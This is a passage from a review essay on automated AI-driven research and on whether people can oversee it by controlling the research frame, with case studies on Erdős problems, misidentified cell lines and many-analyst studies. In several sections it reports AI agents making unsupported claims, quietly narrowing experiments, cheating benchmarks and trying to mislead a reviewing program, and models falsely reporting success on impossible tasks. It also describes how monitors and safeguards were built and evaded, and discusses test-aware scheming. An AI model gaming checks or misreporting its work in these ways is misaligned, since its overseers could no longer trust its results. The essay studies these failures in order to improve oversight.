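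Fei and colleagues argued in August that stronger models were unlikely to stop making unsupported claims, because all eight of their agents made them at nearly the same rate, and because comparing a report with the files beside it takes no ability that the agents lacked. The second point may be right, but the newest models now seem to make that comparison far more often. The count of unauthorised narrowing may also be out of date, because it may leave out the two newest models. Lee and colleagues say that their 64 runs covered all nine agents, but also that they drew the runs from 105 papers, the number seven agents would have produced.

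Models also seem able to learn to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had not just memorised where database gaps tend to be.

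The other reading is that incomplete instructions will always leave the system with choices to make, however good it becomes. HiL-Bench also supports this reading. It kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking, so the missing facts could not be inferred. Even a more capable model could not work out whether a particular hospital counts chemotherapy visits. Si and colleagues' results support this reading less firmly, because their agents were given a complete idea but still had to decide most of the experiment.

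I think the two readings describe different faults. One is going against something the agent already had in writing, as when it leaves a broken baseline in the abstract or drops experiments that the scientist had listed. Better models already leave broken baselines in the abstract less often. They will probably drop fewer listed experiments too, but that will improve more slowly. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the share of the scientists' other conditions that the papers met rose only from 67% to 80%. The other fault lies in choices that nobody specified. A better model will make more sensible choices and may ask about the important ones, but asking about all 1,024 versions of a study would take more of people's time than it saves. Those choices may even become harder to notice, because a paper without obvious errors gives readers less reason to open the code.

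As Fei and colleagues point out, software around the model could refuse to release a report while the agent still rates the result uninterpretable in its own review. It could not do the same when the agent never considered a second hypothesis, because the records would contain nothing to compare with the first.

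## How one framing error spreads through many results

A mistake in the research frame affects every result that depends on it, whereas a mistake in one experiment usually spoils only that experiment's result. Suppose the hospital's records count planned chemotherapy visits as readmissions. All four candidate models then learn to predict those visits, and so does every variant the automated researcher trains to check the winning model. Rerunning the winning model repeats the mistake because the rerun uses the same records.

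The error can also spread beyond a single run. Agents working in parallel share it because they start from the same records and score. Later researchers may reuse the dataset, as two of the civil-war papers did when they inherited leakage from data in which someone else had filled in the missing values. A reviewer may eventually count ten papers as ten pieces of evidence, although all ten rest on the same definition of readmission.

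### What more agents can fix

Let r be the probability that the frame is right, and a the probability that one agent finds the answer when it is. If n agents work independently, and a sound check picks out a success whenever there is one, the project gives the right answer with probability

r(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The table uses a = 0.7.

| Agents | Frame right with probability 0.9 | Frame right with probability 0.5 |
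|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The result never exceeds r. In the middle column, the second and third agents together add 25 percentage points, and the next six add two. The frame is a single point of failure, so if it is wrong, the whole system fails however well the other parts work.

The check can't detect a framing error, because it tests answers against the question as written. Suppose the question is framed wrongly 10% of the time, and one agent finds a passing answer 70% of the time whether or not the frame is right. One agent then delivers a correct answer to the wrong question 7% of the time, and nine agents do so 10% of the time. In both cases, one in ten passing answers is to the wrong question. The share is higher when the faulty version is easier to solve than the intended one, as it was for many of the Erdős problems.

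### Erdős problem 75

One of those problems, Problem 75, shows the path of an error from start to finish. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed so that no two joined points share a colour. The task is to find an infinite graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, that also meets a second condition. For any ε above zero, once n is large enough, every piece of the graph with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no two of them joined.

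According to Feng and colleagues, Erdős stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in a 1995 paper of his own, but incorrectly in another 1995 paper. Feng and colleagues correct a stronger version from that paper by adding the condition that the graph itself must have only ℵ₁ points. The faulty wording later appeared on Bloom's website and, from there, ended up in Aletheia's prompt.

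Aletheia found a correct proof of what it had been asked. It used a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which supplies a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ whose finite pieces need very few colours. With a suitable choice of graph, a piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Points of the same colour have no lines between them, so the most common colour gives a set of at least

n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3)

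unjoined points. For n = 65,536 that means seven colours and more than 9,300 unjoined points. The divisor grows so slowly that the set eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε.

A different Google DeepMind model worked on the stronger version, which asks for a fixed fraction of the n points. Its proof, which needed a repair, builds a graph where the fraction is a quarter. But that graph has more than ℵ₁ points, which only the faulty wording allows. To anyone who didn't know about the missing condition, the two models' different proofs would have seemed to confirm each other.

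The team learned of the fault only after consulting outside experts. The problem's entry, as Feng and colleagues reproduce it, cites all three Erdős papers. Generating more proofs from the same prompt could not have exposed the conflict, but comparing the sources before the run could have.

### Mislabelled cells

In biomedicine, a similar error has lasted for more than half a century. Researchers often experiment on cell lines, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The first human line, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951, and laboratories passed it around informally. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, Stanley Gartler reported in 1967 that HeLa cells had taken over the cultures of 18 other lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found them in more than 40 supposedly unique cultures, and both men met with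 disbelief and resentment.

A wrong label is a fault in the dataset. An experiment on cells labeled "throat cancer" that are really HeLa may be careful and repeatable, but its results provide no evidence specific to throat cancer.

In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) tried to measure how far misidentified cell lines had affected the research literature. They took 451 such lines with no known authentic stock and searched for papers that named one of them in the title, abstract or keywords, or cited the paper that introduced it. They found 32,755 papers, which had received more than 500,000 citations, excluding self-citations. The abstract refers to half a million citing papers, but the figure counts citations, and one paper can cite several of the affected papers.

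Up to 10% of the 32,755 papers may be false hits, and some of the rest are probably sound because any human cell would have served their purpose. But the search also missed papers. *Cell line authentication*, which draws on experience at the *International Journal of Cancer*, describes the total as only a small fraction of the affected papers, because cell line names rarely appear in the fields that Horbach and Halffman searched. It also cites a count of 1,036 papers that misstated the origin of one cell line, HEp-2.

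Exposing an error did not stop its spread. Horbach and Halffman picked three cases at random and followed them.

| Cell line | Label | What the cells were | Papers found | Published after the exposure | Articles citing those papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31 | Prostate cancer | PC-3, another prostate cancer line | 56 | 22 | 2,615 |
| Four thymus lines | Thymus | Liver cancer | 69 | 43 | 2,092 |
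| JCA-1 | Prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 64 | 18 | 3,352 |

Only two of the 22 later ALVA-31 papers mentioned the mix-up. In one ALVA-31 study, the researchers repeated their work on other prostate cancer lines, including PC-3, to check that the result did not depend on one type of cell. That was the right precaution, but the PC-3 test was not an independent check because ALVA-31 and PC-3 are the same cells.

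Researchers still use misidentified cell lines. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports that a January 2024 search found growing use of HeLa-contaminated lines as models of nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. Weiskirchen (2026), in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*, counts 608 known misidentified lines. Of these, 560 have no authentic stock and 145 are actually HeLa.

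Looking a line up in the register is quick, but it catches only known errors. In another article, *Cell line authentication*, the testing company NorthGene reports that 4.7% of the immortalised human lines it authenticated in 2024 were misidentified, and 2.4% in 2025. None of the misidentified lines were in the register. The rates may be higher in laboratories that never send their cells for testing.

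### What a hundred studies are worth

When a reviewer averages many studies, the errors peculiar to each one tend to cancel out, but any error they share stays in the average. Suppose each study's error has variance s², and any two studies' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n studies is then

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The shared part, s²ρ, doesn't shrink as n grows. With ρ = 0.3, ten studies carry as much weight as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred carry as much as 3.3. No number of studies can carry more weight than 1/0.3, or about 3.33, independent ones.

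A shared error also makes the studies look more consistent than they are. The expected variance between their results is only s²(1 − ρ), because the shared error shifts them all equally. With a hundred studies and ρ = 0.3, a reviewer who used the scatter to estimate the standard error of the average would get 0.084s, when the true value is 0.55s, more than six times as large.

Nobody knows ρ, and a reviewer cannot work it out from the studies' results alone. The reviewer has to look at what the studies share, such as a supplier of cells, a benchmark or a prompt. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute raise the same concern about combining correlated evidence that an AI system is safe.

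### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

A natural remedy is to have several groups work on the same question. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams used the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, but each chose its own method.

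The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Together, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height.

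Neither statistical expertise nor the ratings that teams gave each other's methods explained the spread. Registering the plans in advance would not have removed it, because defensible plans can differ. A reader of any one team's paper would have seen only that team's answer.

Having 29 teams analyze the same data also exposed a fault in the dataset. It listed each player's club and league when the data were collected, not when he received each card. Ten teams had used this information as a control, and the fault came to light when one team's leader looked into why some results differed. If all 29 had used it, that difference would not have appeared.

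The data could show a link between skin tone and red cards but not its cause, because they didn't measure how the players behaved on the pitch. Adding more teams of analysts could not fix this. At the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the link was positive and its cause unknown. Far fewer attributed it to referee bias, though whether referees are biased is probably what most people would want to know.

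### Forty runs by two AI agents

Repeating such an exercise with AI agents is much cheaper, but copies of one model might all make the same choices. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) tested this using an earlier study in which 73 human teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They gave the same hypothesis and survey data to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with no memory of its earlier runs.

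The table compares them with 20 of the human teams, drawn at random. Similarity between two analyses is the number of choices they share divided by the number of distinct choices across both.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Estimates that could not rule out zero effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Typical similarity within the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
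| Used the original paper's 13 countries | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents did not converge on a single way of working, and for Claude Code the evidence is good. Codex tried about as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were much more alike. The two agents' analyses also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human ones (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). Both agents varied the choice of countries less than people did, and this choice mattered a good deal in the human study.

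Alizadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added one instruction to the shared prompt, asking the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%. Its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates showing a significant negative effect went from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex declared support in only five runs, up from three.

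Claude Code mostly did this without loosening any stated rule. Twelve of its 20 plans gave no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs then declared support. The success criterion, S, was missing, and the agent filled it in after seeing the results. Someone who treated the 20 reports as independent would see an 18-to-2 majority, but the prompt had produced most of it.

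The instruction was blatant. A milder prompt, which told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, did not change the average estimates and raised the number of supporting runs only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Both models are also older than today's best.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern in 4,946 runs with four still older models on three datasets, including the football one. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and those that openly encouraged a search for support. Excluding the third of runs that an AI auditor rejected as invalid narrowed the gap but did not close it.

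### When agents see each other's work

Agents that review one another may miss an error they all share. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a large US share fund and six hypotheses about how well the market worked. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used relative changes, the method 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instruction sheet contributed, because it asked for an average change per year.

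The agents disagreed about other things, including whether trading volume was rising. Those that measured it in dollars found it rising by 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80–99% among agents whose measures converged.

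Much of this apparent consensus was copying. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents that have read each other's conclusions are no longer independent, so their later agreement adds little evidence.

Using different models helps somewhat. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures and all of those running Claude Opus chose another. Of 35 OpenAI agents that did the same task, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A mixed group would reveal some choices that a group running one model would not, but every model would still receive the same instruction sheet.

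### Using several frames

Changing the frame itself can reveal an error that more agents would only repeat. Suppose two people write separate frames for the same purpose, each frame is right with probability 0.9, and their mistakes are independent. Each frame gets enough agents to find its answer. Both frames are right 81% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time, and in the remaining 18% one is right and the other wrong. Assume that the answers then conflict and that a judge picks the right one with probability j. The chance of ending up with the right answer is

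0.81 + 0.18j

A perfect judge raises the chance that the final answer is right to 0.99, while a judge who tosses a coin leaves it at 0.90, the same as with one frame. The second frame therefore improves the final answer only if somebody can judge better than chance. Even with a poor judge, though, a conflict between the frames is still a warning not to rely on either answer yet, which nine agents in one frame could not provide.

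The two frames also must not share a source of error. Two prompts copied from the same faulty Erdős paper would count as one frame, as would experiments on ALVA-31 and PC-3. A useful second frame might take the problem statement from another source, use a measure with different weaknesses, or use data that somebody else collected for another purpose.

Gao and Xiao built a system that deliberately varies many choices. One agent lists the options for reanalysing a published paper, a second rules out invalid ones before anyone sees a result, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and produced 1,755 estimates.

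The system reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers, but the share of alternative analyses that supported the published conclusion varied widely. For two papers, no alternative gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. For another, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published outcome definition and in 2% of those that used a different one. Five of the papers contained robustness claims that their own data did not support.

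These percentages don't count independent votes, because many of the analyses differ in only one detail and so are as closely correlated as the studies in the variance formula. Gao and Xiao say that the method counts each analysis once, however similar it is to the others, and that it can't count an option no agent proposed. Such gaps may be common. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 of their agents' choices using a list fixed in advance, about a third did not fit the list. In one case, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

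Gao and Xiao leave it to researchers in the field to decide whether the 58% or the 2% reflects the better definition. How hard such a decision is depends on the subject. A DNA profile can identify a disputed cell line, however many papers have used the wrong name. For problem 75, experts had to work out what Erdős had meant. The football analysts debated their choices by email and still ended with 29 different analyses.

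## Whether framing works as a means of oversight

Automated researchers already produce more work than people can check. But a person has time to read a sentence, and one sentence in a prompt can direct or misdirect a hundred experiments. This is an argument for having people control the research frame and leave the rest to the machines.

### The case for overseeing the frame

Correcting a frame before the run wastes no work and takes far less reading than checking the results. In their study of ten failures in AI models, Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods from their agents, each with a short paper. Reading those papers at 20 minutes each would take one person more than 500 hours, while the benchmarks that defined success would fit on a page or two. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best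 ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so it makes sense to use human hours where they affect the most work.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) contains the fullest argument for keeping people in charge of the questions. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI outperforms people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still apply as models improve. They would delegate a research task to AI only if two conditions hold. First, scientists must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable humans must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

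Nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI had ranked first, so Heidari and Mohseni propose requirements that are easier to check. A named researcher must answer for each question, be able to give reasons for pursuing it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They argue that current AI systems can't fill this role because they stake no reputation on their claims and the scientific community can't penalize them. If a faster result would save many lives, Heidari and Mohseni would let a democratic process suspend the requirement that people understand the research, but not the requirement that people direct it.

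### Four conditions

A person can have full authority over how a problem is framed and still have little control over the results. Framing must meet four conditions to be a dependable means of oversight.

| Condition | Example from the hospital that wants fewer readmissions |
|---|---|
| Changing the frame changes the work as intended | A question about the hospital's own practices leads to a study of those practices |
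| People can see faults in the frame | Someone notices that the records count planned chemotherapy visits as readmissions |
| The system cannot get round the frame | The system has no way to read the test patients' outcomes |
| A mistake shows itself | A badly framed question leads to a failed check, not a confident forecast |

### Does the work follow the frame?

Changing how a problem is framed changes what AI researchers produce. Rewording the research area moved Fujimura's agents from studying caches to studying drinking water. Changing the success criterion had a similarly strong effect for Chen and colleagues, who ran two extra agents that could accept a method only if a language model rated it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human researchers'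 ideas had scored 36 and 41, respectively.

The agents delivered the novelty they were asked for, but novelty was only a means to safer models. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Each method was run once, so the differences may be due to chance, but people can still steer the work accurately towards a goal that doesn't make models safer.

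Rules can also have side effects. Fujimura's agents had to find public data to check their answers against, which was a sensible precaution. But Fujimura suggests that an AI researcher's agenda will concentrate where data and outputs are open, so the verification rule also influenced which social problems got attention.

An AI's work can follow a frame very closely when the frame is precise and the task is simple. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes a literature review in which an AI screened papers by checking their titles and abstracts against written criteria. People checked 90 of the papers it had confidently rejected and found no mistakes. If 4% of its confident rejections had been wrong, a sample of 90 would have contained no mistakes only 2.5% of the time (0.96⁹⁰), so the true error rate for these rejections is probably below about 4%.

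### Can people see what is wrong with it?

A frame is short, but a careful reader will find only the faults they know how to recognise. For example, the easy version of Erdős problem 124 was on a public website that specialists used, and the health software used cost as its label, which looked like a reasonable measure of need.

Researchers have begun to design tests of how well experts catch errors in AI-generated research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers outputs with undisclosed flaws to see whether they notice. Nobody has carried out the proposal, and its author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) sets out an experiment in which machine-learning researchers review an agent-written paper and its code, containing 36 planted errors. Some reviewers get help from an AI audit agent.

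Both designs put the faults in the finished work. A test of framing would put them in the instructions instead, for example by specifying a label that measures cost when the aim is to find the sickest patients. Reviewers would have to approve or reject the frame before seeing any results. Such a test would require few resources and would measure the skill that this kind of oversight relies on most.

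Agents could help by asking about gaps in their instructions, but they ask less often than their stated judgment suggests they should. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 invented scenarios in which an agent had to decide whether to go ahead or check with the user. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task than when only judging what an agent should do. Someone who tests a model with hypothetical questions will therefore overestimate how many gaps it will raise.

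### Can the system get round it?

Chen and colleagues built several safeguards to keep agents working within the problem as framed. Agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. The operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. One monitoring program checked each method's code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. Agents had to write that description before seeing any results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

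Some agents still cheated. The researchers flagged 39 methods, some for more than one reason. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewing program. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

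These results are encouraging, with two reservations. The figure of 39 includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The safeguards also depended on a score that a program could compute out of the agents' reach. When an agent is told to carry out an adequate experiment, there is no such evaluator to protect, and the agent can do a smaller experiment without saying so, as many of Lee and colleagues' agents did.

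### Do mistakes show themselves?

The person who sets an impossible task can fail to discover the mistake, even though this should be the easiest framing error to detect because an honest system would fail and say so. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The person who set such a task would have received a report of success instead of learning that the task was impossible. Newer models may well be more honest.

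A frame can also be wrong when the task is possible. Even an honest system will then succeed at the task, and people need a second measure to find the error. In two cases, people planned that measure before the work started. The heart trial counted deaths as well as extra heartbeats. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden and so learned that raising a single benchmark didn't produce a general improvement.

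The hidden benchmark makes framing much more dependable, because people can find out when they have made a poor choice. But this second measure must have different faults from the first, as blood tests and costs did in the health software case. Whether framing can work as oversight depends heavily on whether such a measure exists.

### When there is nothing better to measure

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on the safety of very capable AI has no such measure. They worry that well-meaning agents and people could together produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the research.

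The assessment estimates how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the system, which then helps to assess its own successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore allow an unsafe system to help with the next.

Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is often systematically flawed on fuzzy tasks like deciding what a benchmark score implies about a future system. They also expect the division of work to change as agents improve.

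| | Early automation | Later automation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Raise scores that people have chosen, build test environments, monitor other models | Invent measures and research programmes, propose directions, increasingly write the safety assessment |
| People | Set targets and directions, judge what the results mean, write the safety assessment | Review the agents' output, steer at a high level, allocate resources |

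In the later stage, people act much like a funding body. They still formally control the frame, but agents have written most of it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agent-proposed measures to have flaws that are harder to spot, and every later study that optimises such a measure will inherit its flaws. The shift to agent-written frames has begun on a small scale, since Meta's agent wrote its own benchmarks and the template-free AI Scientist chooses its own measures.

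People may not think to look for some of the flaws in automated research. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well because it knows it is being tested, which would invalidate the result. A person who had approved the question, the measure and the pass mark would have missed this flaw, because it is in the file name.

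The evidence also has to be combined. Suppose a system is equally likely to be scheming or safe, and that a safe system passes every test. A scheming one passes each test half the time, independently, as long as an assumption behind all the tests is correct. If that assumption is wrong, a scheming system passes everything. Let the chance that it is wrong be 10%. After n passes, the probability that the system is scheming is

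(0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1)

| Tests passed | Estimated risk if everyone takes the assumption for granted | Risk with a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

These numbers are made up, but they illustrate the kind of error that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Each test can be sound by its own standards while the combined estimate is far too low. Running more tests after the tenth barely reduces the real risk. Finding out whether the assumption is true, or running a test that doesn't rely on it, would help much more.

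Science has recovered from shared mistakes before. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and later Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues say that safety researchers can't count on the same process, because the result that exposes the mistake could be a catastrophe.

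Their list of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise also includes choosing directions for a body of research. If they are right, framing is one of the human judgments that most need checking, and leaving it to people does not solve the problem.

### Published replies

Chen and colleagues answer part of this argument by limiting what they automate. They use benchmarks fixed in advance to determine whether a method works, so an agent can't succeed by impressing a human judge. They agree that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Their reply therefore applies to failures that people already know how to measure, and agents can still do plenty of work on those.

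Jan Leike of Anthropic makes a more ambitious case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), arguing that researchers can make much of the field measurable. They already have scores for several problems, including PGR for learning from a weak teacher and automated audits for a model's behaviour. For other areas, he suggests writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimise against it, and fixing it when they exploit it, until exploiting it is harder than doing useful work.

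Leike also points out that researchers only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than supervise a superintelligence directly. Since such an AI would work at a human level in their own field, they should be able to understand its output. He says decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small part of researchers' time, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if people kept making those decisions.

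That last point is more about speed than oversight. The decisions that take the least time may affect the most work, as choosing a benchmark does. Leike also concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them. He writes that once models do things people can't follow, the work will be more like raising a score on a test that researchers can't inspect and only partly believe.

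The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

- "Number go up" research has a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text.
- Normal science needs judgment about whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but further experiments can test that judgment.
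- Conceptual research, like much of philosophy, gives people little to go on except thinking and arguing.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. People have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science in fields like physics and biology, even though many of the judgments are fuzzy. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other areas, such as drug research. He is therefore reasonably optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise the conceptual part, such as testing whether breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones makes it more accurate.

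This weakens the argument of Bowkis and colleagues in one respect, because a fuzzy task isn't hopeless if later experiments can correct the answer. But Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include setting overall strategy and prioritizing empirical projects. These are framing decisions, so they belong to the kind of research that worries him most. He considers failure "worryingly plausible" and does not claim that automation will make human judgment reliable in time.

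The disagreement depends partly on which experiments are safe to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it in a dish is safe but reveals less. Most fields, including research on making AI more capable, have tests between these extremes. A doubtful research idea eventually leads to a better or worse benchmark score, and a company can find out whether a product makes money without risking a catastrophe.

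There may be no test of alignment that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Releasing the system is a direct test but an unsafe one, while asking human reviewers for approval is safe but gives a poor signal. Griffin treats whether researchers can find something in between as a central open question for automated alignment. Carlsmith's optimism depends on their finding it, because normal science corrects itself only when researchers can run the informative experiments.

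Griffin's agreement with Bowkis and colleagues shouldn't count as independent support. He wrote the note for colleagues at the same institute, and they credit him with contributing substantially to the core of their paper.

### Advice on the frame

People often ask an AI for help before they choose a question, and even good help can narrow their choice. Suppose an AI gives a researcher a shortlist of five projects out of 1,000 possible ones. Picking one project out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), of which the shortlist supplies about 7.6 and the researcher about 2.3. She has chosen freely from the shortlist and can defend her choice, but the AI made most of the selection before she saw the options.

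Seeing the AI's preference can affect the choice left to the researcher. Heidari and Mohseni cite research on radiologists reading mammograms as evidence that people anchor on an AI's suggestion. They advise researchers to form their own interpretation of a result before asking for the AI's, but admit that nobody can enforce this outside supervised settings because the order can't be observed. The same precaution would make sense for choosing a question.

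Their paper shows how much an AI can contribute to a frame while people remain fully accountable for it. According to its unusually detailed disclosure, Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI, and chose the term "human direction". Anthropic's Claude recommended building the argument on a single principle and identified four of the main objections. Heidari also took the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. This doesn't make the test wrong, and Heidari and Mohseni take responsibility for it by name and give their reasons, as their own rule requires.

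*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that AI tools weaken the human judgment they rely on to choose problems. It cites Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. Researchers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tools caused the narrowing, but it fits the idea that AI tools draw scientists towards quantifiable problems.

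*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) suggests that too little attention goes to how scientists decide which ideas are worth pursuing, though AI may have its deepest effect there. Most discussion of AI in science concerns the stages before and after, when scientists produce ideas and when they come to accept them.

Giving a named person the right to refuse an AI's proposals offers some protection, but only if that person uses the right. An institution could check this by recording how often people reject proposals and occasionally including one that experts already know to be poor. Someone who approved 50 out of 50, including the poor ones, would be signing off on proposals without evaluating them.

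### Whose priorities?

Even a person with good judgment has to judge by some set of values. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher used the term "well-ordered science" for research whose agenda matches what well-informed representatives of the public would agree on after deliberation. By this standard, a frame can be clear, free of errors and faithfully carried out, and still be the wrong one because it serves too few people.

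Drawing on Kitcher, Heidari and Mohseni argue that people partly form their values by deliberating, so there isn't a finished set for an AI to look up. They are answering the objection that an AI with exact knowledge of people's values could choose research questions better than today's funders, who rarely consult those affected. They compare the case to an election, where announcing a computer's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain, because the winner's authority comes from the voting.

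The analogy is more persuasive for a national research budget than for a choice between two catalysts. Heidari and Mohseni accept this and would reserve full deliberation for important decisions. They give the people affected authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers authority over hypotheses and methods, but admit that the boundary isn't sharp. For instance, how much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it.

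Control over framing is also becoming more concentrated. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that science has benefited from having no single agenda, and that large AI systems for science build in the priorities of whoever pays for them. Its example is Genesis, an American programme for AI-driven science whose priorities leave out climate research. A question can disappear without being forbidden, because fewer people will attempt research outside the programme if it is slower and harder to fund. The machines will also outlast the government that chose the priorities.

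Private control raises a similar problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls the choice of objectives a political and ethical decision, and warns that companies may direct the best systems towards profitable products and away from neglected diseases. It recommends public consultation, community representation and ways to appeal against research decisions. Heidari and Mohseni also want funders to support a wide range of questions, and they favour publicly governed AI models for science.

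These proposals make framing slower, and they complicate the idea of one accountable person. A researcher at a company may be named as responsible for every question her agents pursue, but she is accountable to her employer. The people who would benefit from a different question cannot hold her accountable unless some institution lets them.

### Necessary or sufficient?

The claim that oversight requires human control of the frame is easy to confuse with the claim that such control is enough.

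The first claim is right about the success criterion, because if people never decide what counts as an acceptable result, they can approve results only by trusting the AI's view of what is acceptable. But they can make that decision after the run, as scientists using Google's co-scientist do when they judge its hypotheses in the laboratory. Likewise, a hospital could use a treatment that an AI found while pursuing a question it chose itself, provided the treatment passed a clinical trial designed by people. So people don't strictly need to control the question to keep a single result safe. The main argument for controlling it is that people should decide what science is for, which is a claim about values that experiments with agents can't settle.

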